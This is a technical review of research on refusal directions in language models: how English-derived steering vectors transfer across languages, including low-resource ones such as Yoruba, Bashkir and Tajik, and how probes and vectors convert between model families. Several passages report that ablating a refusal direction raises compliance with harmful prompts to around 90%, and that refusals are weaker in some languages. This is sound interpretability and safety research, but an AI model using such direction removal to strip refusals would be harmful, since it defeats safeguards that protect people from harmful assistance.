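Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English prompts used by Arditi and colleagues into 13 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. They computed each language's vector from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and tested the vectors on 572 harmful prompts per language. The models came from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. They translated replies into English where necessary, and a classifier judged whether each reply refused or complied.

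Without steering, three of the models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful prompts in English, 57% to 83% in Yoruba, and at most 29% in the other languages. Adding the vector from English prompts brought compliance close to zero in most languages. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance fell to 0% in most languages but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Vectors from German and Thai prompts worked about as well.

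Removing a direction derived from German, Chinese or Thai raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refuse. Refusals in these languages therefore depend on something they share, which can be found using contrast pairs from any one of them.

The vectors from different languages also had high cosine similarities, and Wang and colleagues give this as the reason they transfer. But the prompts in every language are translations of the same English ones, so any difference in subject between the harmful and harmless sets exists in all 14 languages. That difference would make the vectors similar even if none of them encoded refusal. The steering results are better evidence, although they cover only harmful prompts and do not show how often the added vector causes over-refusal in each language.

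*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares steering with an English vector to steering with a vector from the prompt's own language. Steering a model toward its ordinary assistant persona in nine languages reduced the rate of harmful assistance from 51% to 23%. Same-language vectors did slightly better than the English vector at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points.

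### Languages in which the model seldom refuses

Yoruba was the only language in the 2025 study in which the models usually complied with harmful prompts, so its weaker results could have been specific to Yoruba. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, October 2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. Without steering, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. The table gives the results of adding the English vector in the three new languages.

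| Language | Compliance without steering | Compliance with the English vector | Fall in percentage points | Share of compliance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 0.24 | 0.01 | 23 | 96% |
| Bashkir | 0.88 | 0.41 | 47 | 53% |
| Tajik | 0.92 | 0.43 | 49 | 53% |

Ivanova concludes that the English vector has limited effect in languages that the model represents less like English. At the layer used for steering, the Belarusian refusal direction was closely aligned with the English one, while the Bashkir direction was nearly orthogonal to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Harmful and harmless prompts also formed less distinct groups in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian.

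However, the comparison depends on how one accounts for the different starting compliance rates. The vector removed nearly all compliance in Belarusian and about half in Bashkir and Tajik, but it changed the outcome for about twice as many prompts in those two languages, because Belarusian compliance started at only 24%.

Steering can also have a weaker effect in some languages even when they share the same refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses in any language when an activation scores above 4 along the English refusal direction, and harmful prompts score about 5 in English, 3.5 in Belarusian and 1 in Tajik. Adding 2 units raises the Belarusian score to 5.5 and the Tajik score to 3, so the model starts to refuse in Belarusian but still answers in Tajik, where prompts start further below the threshold. Measuring refusal at several steering strengths would help to distinguish this explanation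 from a real difference in direction.

High compliance causes the opposite problem when researchers remove a direction, because a rate that starts at 0.92 can rise by only 0.08. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left:

Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

Here c is the compliance rate. For the English direction, Δ is about 1.00 in Belarusian, 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik. The model seldom refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, but most of the refusals it does give depend on the English direction. This fits the threshold example and suggests that the languages have more in common than the results of adding the vector imply.

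### When the source language is the problem

The reverse test uses vectors from languages in which the model seldom refuses. Ivanova reports that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any language, but the individual results are more mixed. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance substantially, from 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 5% to 33% in English. Removing the Bashkir direction lowered compliance in Bashkir from 88% to 72%. Δ is −1.30 in this case because the formula divides the 16-point fall by the 12 points between the baseline and 100%. Ivanova counts this as no measurable effect, but it is a clear change, opposite to the one expected.

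These vectors may be poor because the prompts being contrasted differ little in whether the model refuses them. If a model answers 92% of harmful Tajik prompts, comparing harmful with harmless prompts mostly compares two sets of requests that it answers. The two sets can still differ in harmfulness and subject matter. The method of Wang and colleagues discards harmful prompts that the model does not seem about to refuse, but in a language like Tajik this leaves few examples, and probably unusual ones.

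Probes that fail in the language they were trained on can distort comparisons of transfer between languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) trained probes to recognise subject-verb agreement in 17 languages and tested each probe on the other 16. Transfer was worse between languages that differ more in structure, with a correlation of −0.66. But four of the probes did no better than guessing in their own language, so they had nothing to transfer. Without those four languages, the correlation was −0.47, and linguistic distance explained about half as much of the variation. Distance may still matter, since *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) also reports better transfer between languages that a model represents similarly.

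The similarity between directions also depends on the layer. Ivanova read all the directions at layer 30, which was the best layer for English. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at layers 20 to 25. The similarity at layer 30 may therefore be low partly because the model processes these languages at different depths.

Ivanova tested only one model, and some of the measured compliance may not be harmful. The classifier counts every reply that is not a refusal as compliance, including confused answers, which are probably more common in languages the model handles badly. In Belarusian, compliance was 24% before steering but the attack success rate was only 16%. Machine translation may also have made some prompts less harmful or harder to understand. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and was least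 confident about Bashkir.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Wang and colleagues suggest that models refuse less in some languages because they separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when activations lie close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. Yet the model complied with 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German, so poor separation cannot be the whole explanation. Ivanova's scores fit the suggestion better, with 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and less than 0.09 for the other three languages.

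A model can also detect harm without refusing. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, distinguishes these failures from failures to detect harm. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) gives evidence of detection without refusal in a model that handles English and several Indian languages. At layer 11, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages had cosine similarities of about 0.90. But the change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer (cosines of at most 0.10). The model can therefore represent harm similarly in two languages and refuse more often in one of them.

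The two kinds of failure need different remedies. If a model detects harm but does not refuse, adding a refusal vector when a harmfulness probe fires might help. If it does not detect harm, the probe will not fire, and adding the vector to every prompt would cause over-refusal. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that vectors from English improved safety in Hausa, Igala, Igbo and Yoruba, but that the results depended on how the unsteered model behaved. In some cases there was little to improve, and in others steering had the opposite of its intended effect.

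### Why a vector cannot simply be copied

All the languages in these experiments pass through the same layers of the same model, but two different models have separate activation spaces. These spaces often differ in dimension, and a vector with 4,096 entries cannot be added to an activation with 2,048. Even when the dimensions match, the coordinates do not correspond, so one model might represent truth mainly in its first two entries while another might spread the same information over hundreds of others.

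In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) studied a refusal direction in LLaDA 8B, a diffusion language model that starts with a masked reply and fills it in over many steps. Within LLaDA, the direction transferred well between English and Chinese. Removing the English direction reduced refusals of harmful Chinese prompts from 97% to 1%. Applying the same direction directly to Llama 3 8B, which writes one token at a time from left to right, had no measurable effect.

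Shnaidman and colleagues conclude that the two architectures represent safety differently, but the result does not establish this because they did not convert the vector to Llama's coordinates. Without that conversion, the vector is likely to be little better than a random direction in Llama, even if Llama represents refusal in an equivalent way. A copied vector would probably fail in the same way between two separately trained models with the same architecture.

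### Converting a steering vector and a probe

Sadeghi and Becker converted directions between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran both models of a pair on the same 12,800 neutral texts, which were whole and half sentences from Wikipedia, and fitted a linear map that predicts the activations of model B from those of model A:

h_B ≈ M h_A + b

M is a matrix and b is a constant offset. The map is fitted without any texts labelled true or false, so it cannot simply learn to match the two models' truth directions.

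A steering vector v is a change in the activation. If h_A becomes h_A + v, the prediction for model B changes by

[M(h_A + v) + b] − [M h_A + b] = Mv

so the vector to add in model B is Mv, and the offset plays no part. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025), an earlier study of steering large models with vectors from small ones, gives a formula that adds the offset to the converted vector. By this derivation, that would introduce a fixed push unrelated to the intended behaviour.

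A probe is a rule for scoring activations, so it needs a different conversion. To use a probe w from model A on an activation from model B, one first has to estimate what the activation would have been in model A. This takes a second map in the reverse direction, h_A ≈ N h_B + c. The score is then

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + w · c

where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns exchanged. The last term is the same for every text and does not affect the ranking, so the converted probe is Nᵀw.

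Suppose model A has the activation (x, y) and model B represents the same information as (4x, y). Steering along (1, 1) in model A corresponds to steering along (4, 1) in model B. But a probe that calculates x + y in model A has to become (0.25, 1) in model B, because 0.25 × 4x + y = x + y. Using (4, 1) as the probe would give 16x + y, in which y has little weight. Steering vectors and probes convert in the same way when the map between the models is a rotation, because a rotation does not stretch any direction.

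### How much survives the conversion

For each pair of models, Sadeghi and Becker compared the converted direction with the target model's own. For probes, they calculated the share of above-chance performance that remained:

(AUROC of the converted probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

For steering, they divided the effect of the converted mean difference by the effect of the target's own mean difference, comparing the two when they had the same side effect on neutral text. The table gives both shares for truthfulness and the results of applying each direction's conversion to the other.

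| From and to | Probe, correct conversion | Probe, wrong conversion | Steering, correct conversion | Steering, wrong conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81% | 62% | 64% | 61% |
| Llama to Gemma | 89% | 10% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen to Llama | 83% | 74% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88% | 10% | 53% | 21% |
| Gemma to Llama | 91% | 83% | 62% | −13% |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89% | 87% | 69% | −3% |

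The correct conversion did better than the wrong one in every row, but most of the large differences involve Gemma. Between Llama and Qwen, the gap was much smaller.

The researchers also tested sentiment, which gave 12 combinations of concept and model pair. Probes kept 81% to 91% of their above-chance performance, and steering kept 44% to 93% of its effect. Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. The researchers had decided in advance to count at least 80% as strong sharing and less than 50% as weak. By these criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two limits. Two sentiment cases showed strong sharing of both the probe and the steering vector. One truthfulness case, from Llama to Gemma, showed strong sharing of the probe but weak sharing of the steering vector.

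The comparison also favours probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the separation between true and false examples, its AUROC falls to about 0.90, which keeps 84% of its above-chance performance. Measured by separation, the converted probes kept 65% to 79% and did better than steering in nine cases instead of 11, including all six truthfulness cases. The cases also overlap because they all come from three models, so an oddity in one model can affect many results.

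Part of the loss in steering may come from the map, which explained 48% to 70% of the variation in activations on new neutral text but only 13% to 26% on the truthfulness texts. However, map quality does not explain the differences between pairs of models. Among the truthfulness cases, steering was weakest with the maps into Gemma, which fitted best, and strongest with the map from Gemma to Qwen, which fitted worst.

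After conversion between models, probes for "unknown", which indicate whether a model can answer a question correctly, kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. Steering toward "unknown" kept 30% to 79% of its effect on abstention. The sets of questions that the models could not answer overlapped only moderately, so a converted vector can carry a general tendency to abstain but not the source model's ability to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

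### Other maps, layers and architectures

Earlier work on maps between models mostly used models from the same family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B versions. It fitted the map using the vectors that each model uses to score output tokens, so it needed no activations for this step. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took vectors that change the language of a reply and moved them from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. Models in one family often share a tokenizer and much of their training data, so transfer between them is less surprising than transfer between families.

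Researchers also have to choose which layers to match. The usual method pairs layers at the same relative depth, so layer 8 of 16 corresponds to layer 16 of 32. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues instead trained a small network to choose a weighted mixture of source layers for each target layer (*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, October 2026). They tested it on 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

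The learned matches roughly followed depth, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers. Limiting each target layer to one source layer, or using the same weights for every prompt, made the predictions worse. For 81% to 85% of test prompts, depending on the models' relative sizes, the predicted activation was closer to the target model's real activation for that prompt than to its activation for any other prompt. When layers were matched by relative depth instead, this was true for 69% to 76% of prompts. The gains were largest between different model families.

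Sudakov and colleagues converted one model's activations and scored them with another model's hallucination probe on TriviaQA. Their alignment method improved the results only modestly, with an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were matched by relative depth. It also transferred refusal steering more effectively than the alternatives. A vector that fails at one layer of another model may therefore have been applied at the wrong depth, or may need information from several layers.

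Refusal directions can also transfer between architectures after conversion. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* fitted maps between models with and without attention, and the converted directions affected refusal much more than random directions put through the same map. But unlike Sadeghi and Becker, the researchers fitted the maps on harmful and harmless prompts, so a flexible map could learn to turn one model's harmful-minus-harmless difference into the other's. To rule this out, they repeated the test with a pure rotation, which still worked.

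A rotation is a stricter test, but it does not remove the concern entirely. If the prompts differ most in whether they are harmful, the best rotation will align that difference across the two models, whatever it represents in each. Fitting the rotation on neutral text and then testing refusal would be more convincing. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) similarly fits a rotation on vectors for some words and tests steering on others. It concludes that models' concept vectors approximately match after a rotation.

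### What shared structure would explain

A map between models fitted on ordinary text can transfer a truth or refusal direction that was not used to fit it. This could be because the models arrange their features in similar ways, which might result from similar training text, a common base model, or training on another model's outputs. Within one model, features shared across languages would also explain why contrast pairs in German, Thai and English yield nearly the same refusal direction.

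If a vector mixes refusal with harmfulness and wording, even a perfect map between two models would transfer the whole mixture. Steering would then work in the new model, with the same side effects. Successful transfer is therefore evidence that the two models share whatever the vector encodes, but not that the vector encodes only what it is named for.

Even if models shared the same structure, they might not behave alike. Post-training determines much of how a model uses its representation of harm, and it can leave the same model refusing in English but complying in Tajik. A transfer could also fail because of the source vector, the map, the layer or the steering strength, so a failure does not prove that the structure differs. Testing a second concept with the same map can narrow down the cause. From Llama to Qwen, steering kept 93% of its effect for sentiment and 64% for truthfulness,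 so the map was not failing in general, although it also fitted the truthfulness texts less well.
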